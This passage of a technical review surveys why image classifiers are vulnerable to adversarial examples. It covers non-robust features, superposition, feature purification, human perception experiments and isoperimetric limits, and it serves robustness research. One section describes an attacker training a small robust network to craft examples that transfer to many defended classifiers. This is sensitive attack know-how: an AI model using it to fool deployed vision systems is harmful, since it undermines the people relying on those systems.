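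The network had to give different answers to nearly identical images. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel, so if one is labelled "black", the network can match both labels only by changing its answer between them. With about a thousand wrong labels to fit, the boundary between its answers runs close to every image. Nakkiran notes that the pixel noise and the label noise are both necessary. Without the pixel noise, a mislabelled white image would be identical to the correctly labelled ones, and no network could fit them all. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust.

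### What the two experiments settle

In a reply on the same page, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can come from flaws and say they never claimed otherwise. They claim that useful non-robust features exist, so a network would still be vulnerable after every flaw was repaired. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer. His examples don't transfer, and a new network learns nothing from them, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared, useful patterns.

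Nakkiran's objection to their definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, such as one that detects ears, one can define a second function that gives the same value on every natural photograph and the opposite value on slightly altered ones. That function is useful and non-robust by their definition, so every dataset contains non-robust features and we learn nothing about the data from the definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition allows related artificial features, which combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. They defend their claim with the experiment, in which a new network learned something about ordinary images from the changes made by PGD, whereas it would have learned nothing about them from reversed artificial features. The evidence for useful fragile patterns therefore comes from the 43.7%, not from the definition.

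Both causes exist, and how often each occurs matters for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared the four networks' average answer before and after the attack. They divided the change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' average answer about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means that it affected only the network under attack.

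When the attack could make only very small changes to CIFAR-10 images, a sizable share of the successful examples scored near 0, meaning that they exploited flaws of the attacked network alone. Once the allowed changes passed a certain size, most successful examples exploited patterns that the other networks shared. Exploiting a flaw thus often takes a smaller change, but PGD mostly exploits shared patterns once it has room to alter them. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of example lie on a continuum. In scoring examples, they assume that networks of one design learn much the same patterns whatever their starting weights.

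They also found that flaws are easily disturbed. They took adversarial images with changes of up to 16 per pixel and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts that the networks had seen in training. After ordinary PGD, 95.1% of the images kept the attacker's intended wrong label. After Nakkiran's attack, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This doesn't make random changes a defence, because the attack wasn't designed to survive them, but it suggests that a flaw usually covers a small region and that most nearby images fall outside it.

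Adversarial training made networks resist small changes that exploit their flaws, and attackers needed changes of about 32 per pixel on CIFAR-10 to alter the shared patterns enough to fool them. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low if the weights shift a little, protected mainly against flaws, so some of these errors can be removed without training on adversarial examples.

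### Useful for what?

A pattern can predict a picture's label without containing any other information about the picture. In experiments on planted triggers, for example, a meaningless mark that always appears with one label perfectly predicts that label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed a stricter test, in which a feature must be useful for several ways of learning, not just for matching images to labels.

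Li and colleagues followed the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to build two versions of CIFAR-10, one from the features of an adversarially trained network and the other from those of an ordinary network. They trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which use no labels, a network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original images.

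The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the original study, which tested only training with labels, the two kinds had looked almost equally useful, with scores of 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples made for a network trained one way also rarely fooled networks trained another way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a way of learning.

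Li and colleagues extracted both the robust and the non-robust features from a network trained with labels. The robust features remained useful in every kind of training, so the extraction method doesn't by itself explain why the non-robust ones suit training with labels. The finding doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, because a classifier trained with labels still relies on the non-robust features and an attacker can still reverse them. It does make giving them up look like less of a loss, since a network that learned in another way might hardly need them. Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training that combines several ways of learning.

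Other work suggests that the value of these patterns varies with the images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim of Ilyas and colleagues to medical scans, where a robust network responded to more anatomically meaningful parts of the picture than a non-robust one. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a set of unaltered test images, which robust networks classify better than standard networks do because non-robust features mislead the standard networks. Adversarial training can thus remove some errors on unaltered images, though it usually adds more than it removes.

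### Three features in two dimensions

The remaining explanation is that the vulnerability comes from how a network stores what it has learned, whether or not the patterns are fragile in the data. Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each thing the network detects, such as fur, as a direction in the space of those numbers. "Feature" here means one of these directions, not a function of the image. A layer with two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. If it stores three features, some of their directions must overlap, so a change in one feature also changes the reading of another. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and the unwanted effect interference.

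An example by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, places three features in a plane:

- feature 1 points along (1, 0);
- feature 2 points along (0, 1);
- feature 3 points along (0.71, −0.71).

The layer stores an input by multiplying each feature's direction by the amount of that feature and adding the results. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored point by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. Suppose the network has to name the largest feature, and the input contains 0.5 of feature 1, 0.6 of feature 2 and none of feature 3. The stored point is (0.5, 0.6), and the readings are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.07, so the network correctly answers "2".

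Now an attacker adds 0.1 of feature 3. The stored point moves to (0.57, 0.53), and the readings become 0.57, 0.53 and 0.03. The network answers "1", although feature 2 is still the largest in the input. With a third dimension, all three directions could be at right angles, and the readings would be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The attacker could then change the answer only by making another feature the largest, which would also change the correct answer.

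The direction of the overlap matters too. If feature 3 pointed along (0.71, 0.71), adding some of it would raise the readings of features 1 and 2 equally, so it could not change which of the two is higher. But the original input would then give a reading of 0.78 for feature 3, and the network would get it wrong without any attack.

Networks can tolerate such overlaps because most features are absent from most inputs. Suppose 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary input might contain two of them at full strength, which adds 0.2 to the target's reading. The network can learn to ignore readings below 0.3. But an attacker who turns on all 200 features at a strength of 0.05 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if the target were fully present. As in the linear account of 2014, many small changes add up, but here the overlaps determine which changes help the attacker.

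### Testing the link in small networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this explanation and showed that the vulnerability of small artificial networks rose with the number of features they stored per dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), put the increase at more than threefold for changes one tenth the size of an average input. The 2022 paper was cautious about how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains, because there were good explanations that did not need it.

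Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the idea by training 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, varying how often the features occurred. The rarer the features, the more of them a network stored and the more vulnerable it became. For one type of attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

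They then trained similar networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the two networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average without adversarial training. Crowding did not fully explain vulnerability even here, since the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features would suggest. Vulnerability also dipped when features paired up in opposite directions along the same line, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

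Stevinson and colleagues worked with classifiers, in which success is easier to define. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. The network had to pass its information through a narrow layer. For a linear network of this kind, they proved that the best small L2 change for pushing an input from class j towards class k is proportional to

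Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here W is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, Wᵀ is its transpose, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. If the directions overlap, this change also alters the evidence for unrelated classes, as feature 3 did in the example. The attacks that PGD found matched the formula with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match).

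When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. The next table shows how accuracy under attack fell as more classes shared each dimension.

| Size of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
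| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Results from these networks suggest another explanation of transfer. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Two networks might therefore share adversarial examples because they arrange their features the same way, even if none of those features is fragile in the data.

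### Testing the link in image classifiers

Crowding of this kind is common in real networks. ResNet-18, for example, chooses among the 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers. Showing that crowding causes their vulnerability is much harder, because nobody knows all the features in a real network.

Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions in a long list, and it should do this less well when the features overlap more. They applied these to versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training and found that the activity of more robust versions was easier to rebuild. They could not reduce superposition directly in a real network to see whether robustness increased. Shi and colleagues add that other differences between the networks might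 explain the result, and that nobody has tested for these.

A different measure gave a different result. According to Shi and colleagues, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the effective number of features from how evenly activity spreads over the directions an autoencoder finds. By that estimate, adversarial training can increase the number of features when the task is simple and the network has room to spare, and reduces it when the task is complex or the network has little room. Either adversarial training doesn't always reduce crowding, or at least one of the two measures is misleading.

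Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by looking only at the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of dimensions available for the ten classes. With two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the two it was aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16.

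Giving the classes more room made the attacks look different, but it hardly made the networks more robust:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that vulnerability is not just a side effect of a weaker network, since accuracy on unaltered images rose steeply while accuracy under attack stayed low. The figures are also evidence against crowding in the last layer as the main cause in these classifiers. Removing the crowding eliminated adversarial examples in the small artificial networks, but eliminated almost none here. The experiment could not rule out crowding in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not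 that a network without it would be safe. Shi and colleagues also regard superposition's importance in real deep networks as an open question.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects crowding with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In its experiments, the features that networks dropped had interfered with others more, on average, than the ones they kept. If this is right, a feature can be fragile partly because of where the network stores it. The rising feature counts in simple tasks show that this explanation doesn't hold for every network.

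### Which errors retraining could finish off

More ordinary training will not remove errors that come from useful patterns, because relying on those patterns lowers the loss. Adversarial training can remove these errors by making the patterns unreliable, but only if the training attack can reverse the patterns. A pattern that survives every permitted L∞ change but not a small rotation stays as useful as before, so it still causes errors. If the network stops using a pattern that was its best evidence for some images, it will misclassify those images even without an attack, and the vulnerability has partly moved. This drop in accuracy is not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and adversarial training finds it although ordinary training does not.

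Flaws are the errors most likely to move. Retraining a network from a new random start makes nearly all of the old adversarial examples harmless, as Nakkiran's 0.8% shows. But the new network presumably has as many flaws of its own, since his method doesn't depend on a special choice of target. Adversarial training does better because it keeps searching for new flaws while the network learns, and the results of Crawford and colleagues suggest that it removes many of them for small changes. It doesn't search outside the ball, so it could create new flaws there without anyone noticing. Flaws caused by fitting wrong labels should also become rarer with cleaner data or earlier stopping.

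Of the three explanations, crowding comes closest to describing a vulnerability that training can only move. For any three directions of length 1 in a plane, the squares of the three overlaps add up to at least 0.75, a minimum reached when the directions are 120 degrees apart. In the example above they add up to 1. Training can shift the overlap from one pair of features to another, but it cannot bring the total below 0.75 while all three features keep their full strength. Removing the overlap entirely requires the network to drop a feature or gain a dimension. The total is not an exact measure of vulnerability, since some arrangements are safer than others.

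The small networks of Gorton and Lewis stored fewer features under adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis infer that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network must always give up some of its capacity to become robust. A wider network could avoid this loss, as Christiano's guess about larger networks would suggest, but only if it used the extra room to separate the features it already had. Stevinson and colleagues expect larger networks to fill much of that room with new features instead, because a task such as predicting internet text involves an almost endless number of rare things worth storing.

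## What adversarial training changes inside a network

Davis's critic suspected that adversarial training fixes symptoms without fixing their cause. If so, it should leave a network's learned features mostly unchanged. Researchers can check this by comparing the network's weights before and after adversarial training, and by testing which kinds of image changes still fool it.

### A faint mixture in every neuron

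Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proposed that ordinary training leaves a small impurity in each neuron's weights and that adversarial training removes it. They proved this for a small network and artificial data, in which every input combines a few features from a very long list:

x = Mz + ξ

Here z gives the strength of each feature (zero for nearly all of them), M converts the strengths into pixel values, and ξ is noise. The correct label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths. After ordinary training, many neurons have weights of roughly the form

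feature j + (k/d) × (sum of all the other features)

where d is the number of features in the list and k is the number present in a typical input. Each feature in the sum has the sign that favours the positive label. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a "dense mixture" because it contains a trace of everything.

Suppose the list has a million features and an image contains 400 of them, 210 with a strength of +0.05 and 190 with −0.05. The strengths add up to 1, so the correct label is positive. The network has one neuron per feature. Each neuron ignores readings between −0.025 and 0.025 and passes on the rest, which the network adds up. A neuron's mixture contains 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004 of every other feature, which raises its reading by about 0.0004. Over the 400 active neurons, this raises the total from 1 to about 1.16.

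An attacker now lowers all million features by 0.00001, a change whose L2 size is one hundredth of the image's. Each mixture adds up these drops, so each reading falls by 0.0004 × 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 0.004. Over 400 neurons, the total falls by 1.6, to about −0.44, and the answer flips. Without the mixtures, the same attack would lower the total by only 0.004, and the best attack of this size, which concentrates on the 400 features in the image, would lower it by 0.2.

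The example also suggests that ordinary training keeps the mixtures because they push the total slightly further towards the correct answer on unaltered images. Gradient descent adds to the weights any pattern that agrees with the label on average, and the sum of all features is such a pattern. No ordinary image contains a faint trace of every feature at once, so the training data doesn't expose the weakness.

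In this setting, an ordinarily trained network has nearly perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs but nearly zero accuracy under small L2 attacks. This happens even with unlimited data and with features that are all at right angles to one another, so neither a shortage of examples nor crowding of features can be the cause. The successful attack depends on the data, not on the network's random start, which is another explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Adversarial training makes the network robust to every attack of the same size while changing only a tiny part of the weights.

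Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that linear classifiers cannot become robust on these data. A linear classifier has no threshold, so in the example it would add up all one million drops and its total would fall by 10. This supports Christiano's guess that robustness requires a more complex network than ordinary accuracy does.

The proof rests on strong assumptions. The network has two layers, its output weights are fixed, and its thresholds rise on a schedule set by hand. The features occur independently, and adversarial training starts from a network that has finished ordinary training. A single gradient step is enough to produce the training attacks, whereas in deep networks adversarial training with one-step attacks can collapse. Microsoft Research, where Allen-Zhu worked, called the finding "still very provisional" in a summary for general readers. It noted that natural images have much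 richer structure than these data, so the mixtures in real networks may look different.

Experiments on real networks broadly fit the theory. An ordinary ResNet-34 correctly classified more than 80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but none under attack. After adversarial training, it correctly classified more than 65% of unaltered images and more than 42% under attack. Allen-Zhu and Li used cosine similarity to compare each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training. They report that most neurons stayed close to their earlier weights, with similarities of around 0.8 or more, while the weights of different neurons had little similarity to each other.

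A similarity of 0.8 still leaves room for a considerable change, since 36% of the squared length of the new weights can point in a new direction. Some similarity is also expected because adversarial training started from the original weights. The critic's prediction still seems partly right, since adversarial training keeps most of what each neuron had learned. But if the theory is correct, the small part it removes caused the vulnerability, at least to attacks of the size used in training.

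### What the altered features respond to

A small change in a network's weights can greatly change what it responds to. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that robust classifiers learn representations that differ fundamentally from those of ordinary classifiers and agree better with human perception. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar difference in the attacks. Those computed from an ordinary network's gradients looked like random noise, while those computed from an adversarially trained network's gradients resembled parts of real objects.

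Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested what a network's internal representation captures. They took the list of activations R(x) in the layer just before the output, chose a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and searched for the change δ that minimised

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

One way to test whether a network's representation records what a picture shows is to alter a source picture until its representation closely matches that of a target picture. If the representation does record what a picture shows, the altered source should look like the target. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the representations matched closely, but the picture still looked like the source. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result resembled the target, even when the starting image was random noise or the target belonged to a class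 absent from the network's training data.

Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from the source. A small change was enough to bring the ordinary network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network required a limit much larger than the ball used in training. Adversarial training therefore changed the network's behaviour well outside that ball, which is hard to explain if it only patched the errors the training attack found.

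In another experiment, researchers changed an image to make one neuron's activation as large as possible. For ordinary networks, the results were mostly meaningless patterns. For robust networks, different starting images produced the same recognisable feature, which also appeared in the test images that activated the neuron most. However, judging what is recognisable is partly subjective, and a network with recognisable features can still fail on rotated or foggy images.

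Pictures of adversarial examples can also make a network seem more robust than it is. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes L2 attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which hardly reduced its accuracy until the changes reached a size of about 4. By then, the attack was visibly altering digits, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Davis took this as a sign that the network classified digits as people do. But the attack followed gradients, and this network's threshold hides L2 errors from such searches. Smaller changes that do not make a digit look like another may therefore fool it too.

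Adversarial training is only one way to make a network's representations robust. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) compared it with adding random variation, like that in biological neurons, to a network's responses. Both methods made networks more robust, but the resulting representations had different geometry. In the networks with random variation, the representations of clean and attacked inputs overlapped.

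### Attacks that also change people's answers

If a robust network relies on the same features as people, the changes that still fool it should often fool people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) with four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. They then used PGD to compute changes of up to 30 for each network.

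Each image had 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, and two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart in Euclidean distance. The strongest attacks changed an image by a distance of 30, ten times the limit of 3 used to train the middle robust network. Spread evenly, a change of 30 moves each value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a change of 3 moves it by about 2.

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. In each trial, participants saw one picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Some pictures had been altered only to move the network away from the correct category, and others to move it toward a particular wrong one.

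With changes of size 30 made using the network trained at 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture's category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes made using the network trained at 10 steered people towards a chosen category about as well, but had to be larger to disrupt their answers. Changes from the network trained at 1 had weaker effects, and those from the ordinary network hardly affected people.

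Two controls make it unlikely that the size of the changes alone caused the effect. Random changes of size 30 did not affect people's judgements, and blending in part of a real picture from the target category, up to the same size, did not lead people to choose that category. The effect varied little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on an unusually short glimpse.

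Steering also worked from other starting pictures. People chose the intended category 55% of the time when it started from miscellaneous photographs and 70% when it started from pure noise. But the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing, and with only nine options, a person can choose the nearest match to a picture without seeing the animal in it.

This is strong evidence that many of the attacks that still fool a robust network alter something people use to recognize an image. In some of these cases, as with the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, the network may not be making an error.

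But the experiment does not show that every remaining attack works this way. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted the networks. Many smaller changes must therefore have fooled the networks without affecting people, and those are still adversarial examples. Changes generated with networks trained on L∞ attacks were also much less effective at steering people, although the usual benchmarks for robust image classifiers use L∞. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may miss some changes that would affect people and predict others that would not.

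### Neurons and slight biases

Guo, Lee and colleagues found similar sensitivity in the brain in an earlier experiment, reported in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022). They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps identify objects. An attacker cannot compute gradients through a brain, so the researchers fitted an artificial network to the recordings and attacked that network instead. They showed the resulting images to the monkey, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated this over six days.

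Sensitivity here is the largest change in a site's response, divided by how much its response normally varies between images. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the biological sites, while those in two networks trained on L2 attacks of size 3 were slightly less sensitive than the biological sites. The biological figure is a lower bound, because the attacks came from an imperfect copy of those sites and, at the smallest attack size tested, the effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

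The comparison concerns single neurons, not the monkey's ability to recognise objects. When Guo and colleagues asked people to detect changes of size 1, which measurably altered the neurons' responses, people were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Guo and colleagues suggested that the brain might correct such disturbances at a later stage, or that primate vision might be less robust than it seems. Gaziv and colleagues' results favour the second explanation for larger changes. Those results need some caution because, as Guo and colleagues point out, pasting in another object is enough to fool people above an L2 size of about 20. But steering began well below this size. At a size of about 9, people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time.

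Even changes made on ordinary networks can influence people slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, sometimes when neither showed one. The limit on how much each pixel could change ranged from 2 to 16 on the usual 0–255 scale, and people could look for as long as they liked. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

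In one of these experiments, the second version contained the same change flipped from left to right, so the two changes were equally large and people could not have been responding to size alone. An earlier experiment in the same paper used changes of up to 32 and very brief viewing. Its result is less clear because such large changes may have hidden parts of the picture. The slight bias does not contradict Gaziv and colleagues, who found almost no effect from ordinary networks, because choosing between two nearly identical pictures can reveal an influence too weak to change what someone calls a single picture.

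*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could anticipate a network's labels for many kinds of images that fool it, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, and some of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial cues. People's ability to guess a network's label is therefore poor evidence that they see what the network detects. It is better evidence when altering an ordinary photograph changes what people call it.

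### Robust networks as a source of attacks

Shared features could also help an attacker. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image-network designs on ImageNet. To measure transfer, they made adversarial examples on four small designs and tested them on eight larger ones, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. They used an attack designed to transfer between different kinds of network, which could change each pixel by up to 16. The table gives the targets' average accuracy. The first row is calculated from the paper's figures for individual networks.

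| Images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Examples made on ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Examples made on adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected the targets well against examples from ordinary networks, but it made them do worse than ordinary versions of the same designs against examples from other robust networks. The before-and-after test requires an attack made against each target, so these results can't confirm that a vulnerability has moved, though it looks that way. The networks had trained on changes of only 2 per pixel, and under a direct attack of 5 per pixel, none of those with reported results kept more than 12.8% accuracy. At 16 per pixel, both versions of each target probably already had many errors, and adversarial training changed which of them an attacker could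 find by using another network.

Awad and colleagues attribute the result to shared features. They estimated which pixels each network relied on most. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. If robust networks all use the main parts of an object, a change that disrupts those parts should fool most of them. Feature purification implies the same, since networks without the mixtures should resist attacks that exploit them but remain open to attacks on the features themselves.

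The exceptions also fit this explanation. Adversarial examples from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for examples from the robust DenseNet-121. Ordinary networks with closely related designs can share fragile patterns specific to that family, so an attacker who knows the target's design may not need a robust network to craft examples.

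These transferred examples are errors only if people still see the original object in them. If every colour value moves by the full 16, the L2 size is about 24, which is within the range where Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers, so some of the pictures may no longer clearly show their original object. But Awad and colleagues trained on L∞ attacks, which produced weaker effects on people, and they did not ask anyone to label the pictures. Collecting those labels would separate the targets' errors from pictures that people also see differently.

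The practical hazard remains for every picture that people still recognise. An attacker without access to a defended network could train a small robust network and prepare attacks on that, and one set of examples might then work against many defended systems. The risk depends on the size of the changes and the strength of the defence, since such attacks rarely succeeded against the strongest ImageNet defence in *RobustBlack*. Awad and colleagues recommend that evaluations measure both how well a network resists attack and how well its adversarial examples transfer to other networks.

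## Whether mathematics makes the vulnerability unavoidable

Better training, cleaner data and wider networks might remove many more errors, unless every classifier faces the same limit. One family of theorems establishes such a limit and makes the carpet comparison exact. Under some conditions, a classifier with a given error rate cannot have its errors far from most inputs, however they are arranged.

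### A ceiling on the distance to an error

Suppose each coordinate of an input varies independently, following a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and a classifier gets a share μ of the inputs wrong. The wrong inputs form an error region, which can have any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in the form that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, implies that at least half of all inputs lie within an L2 distance of

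−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from the error region. Φ⁻¹ is the function that appears in the formula for randomised smoothing, and it is negative when μ is below one half. An error rate of 1% gives a distance of 2.33σ, and an error rate of one in a million gives 4.75σ.

The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but the more dimensions there are, the smaller these distances are relative to a typical input's distance from the centre of the distribution. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical input of that size lies about 388σ from the centre (388 is the square root of 150,528). A step of 2.33σ is 0.6% of that distance.

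For a given error rate, the median distance to the nearest error is largest when all the errors lie on one side of a flat boundary. The next table shows this distance for four arrangements of errors in many dimensions, each with a 1% error rate.

| Where the errors lie | Median distance to an error |
|---|---|
| Beyond a flat boundary on one side | 2.33σ |
| Half of them on each of two opposite sides | 1.90σ |
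| Among the inputs farthest from the centre | 1.64σ |
| In a thin flat slice through the centre | 0.66σ |

A training method that moved the errors from the central slice to one side would make the median distance 3.5 times as long without removing any of them. Moving errors can therefore be a real gain, but it cannot raise the median distance above 2.33σ. Exceeding that limit requires fewer errors, and cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the limit.

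The ceiling would be alarming if images were like this. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 2.33σ is 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by about 0.4 of a level on the 0-to-255 scale, which nobody would notice.

However, neighbouring pixels do not vary independently. In the extreme case, all the values would rise and fall together. The images would then vary along one direction with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 388 = 97, and the ceiling would be about 226 instead of 0.58. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) proved in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that, for Gaussian data and L2 distances, σ becomes the standard deviation along the direction in which the data vary most. Whether the ceiling matters for photographs therefore depends on how photographs vary.

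### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested trained networks against a ceiling of this kind in an experiment known as Adversarial Spheres, described in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input was a random point in 500 dimensions at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the centre, and the network had to tell which distance it was. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

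They then attacked it with PGD, returning the point to its own sphere after each step, so the correct label could not change and every attacked point could have appeared in the data. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error has an upper limit. For a fixed error rate, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows. In 500 dimensions, their approximate formula puts it at about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. They trained networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and all came close to the limit for their error rate, so these networks could have become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

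The theorem does not apply to a classifier without errors, and one of their networks became perfect. Its boundary has the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z values are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the α values are learned. The network is right everywhere if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, all of them did, and the network had no adversarial examples.

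After training on only a million points, the same kind of network made no errors on 20 million random test points, although more than half of its α values were outside the permitted range. At a random point, the squared coordinates are all small, so the sum depends mainly on the average α. If that average is 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network classifies both correctly. An attacker can look for an axis with α = 1.5 and move an inner point towards it. Once 29% of the point's squared length lies along that axis, the sum passes 1 and the network misclassifies the point.

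Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps they could again find adversarial examples. Ordinary training created these errors because greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, even if the network starts to get very rare points wrong.

Other researchers have constructed robust classifiers for the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) derives one from the distances between data points, and notes that standard networks are extremely hard to train robustly on this task in high dimensions. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a general method for this conversion, but the distance it guarantees on the spheres is smaller than the best possible. Robust classifiers therefore exist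 for this task, but training fails to find them.

The spheres may also be unusual because their errors lie among inputs the data could contain. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a harder visual task and trained on almost unlimited data. They found adversarial examples nearly everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When they restricted the attack to images the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the remaining errors were difficult cases near the true boundary. The isoperimetric argument concerns errors on images the task could produce, so it puts no limit on removing the 90% that lie outside them.

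### Errors in random noise

The distribution of photographs is unknown, but adding Gaussian noise to one photograph produces copies with a known distribution. Ford and colleagues used such copies to apply the inequality to real image classifiers. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of all the copies must lie within 2.33σ of an error, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise.

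No such theorem holds for the clean image, but the distance to the nearest error can be calculated for a linear classifier. If the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. For a linear classifier, even a few errors in strong noise therefore mean that there is also an error very close to the clean image.

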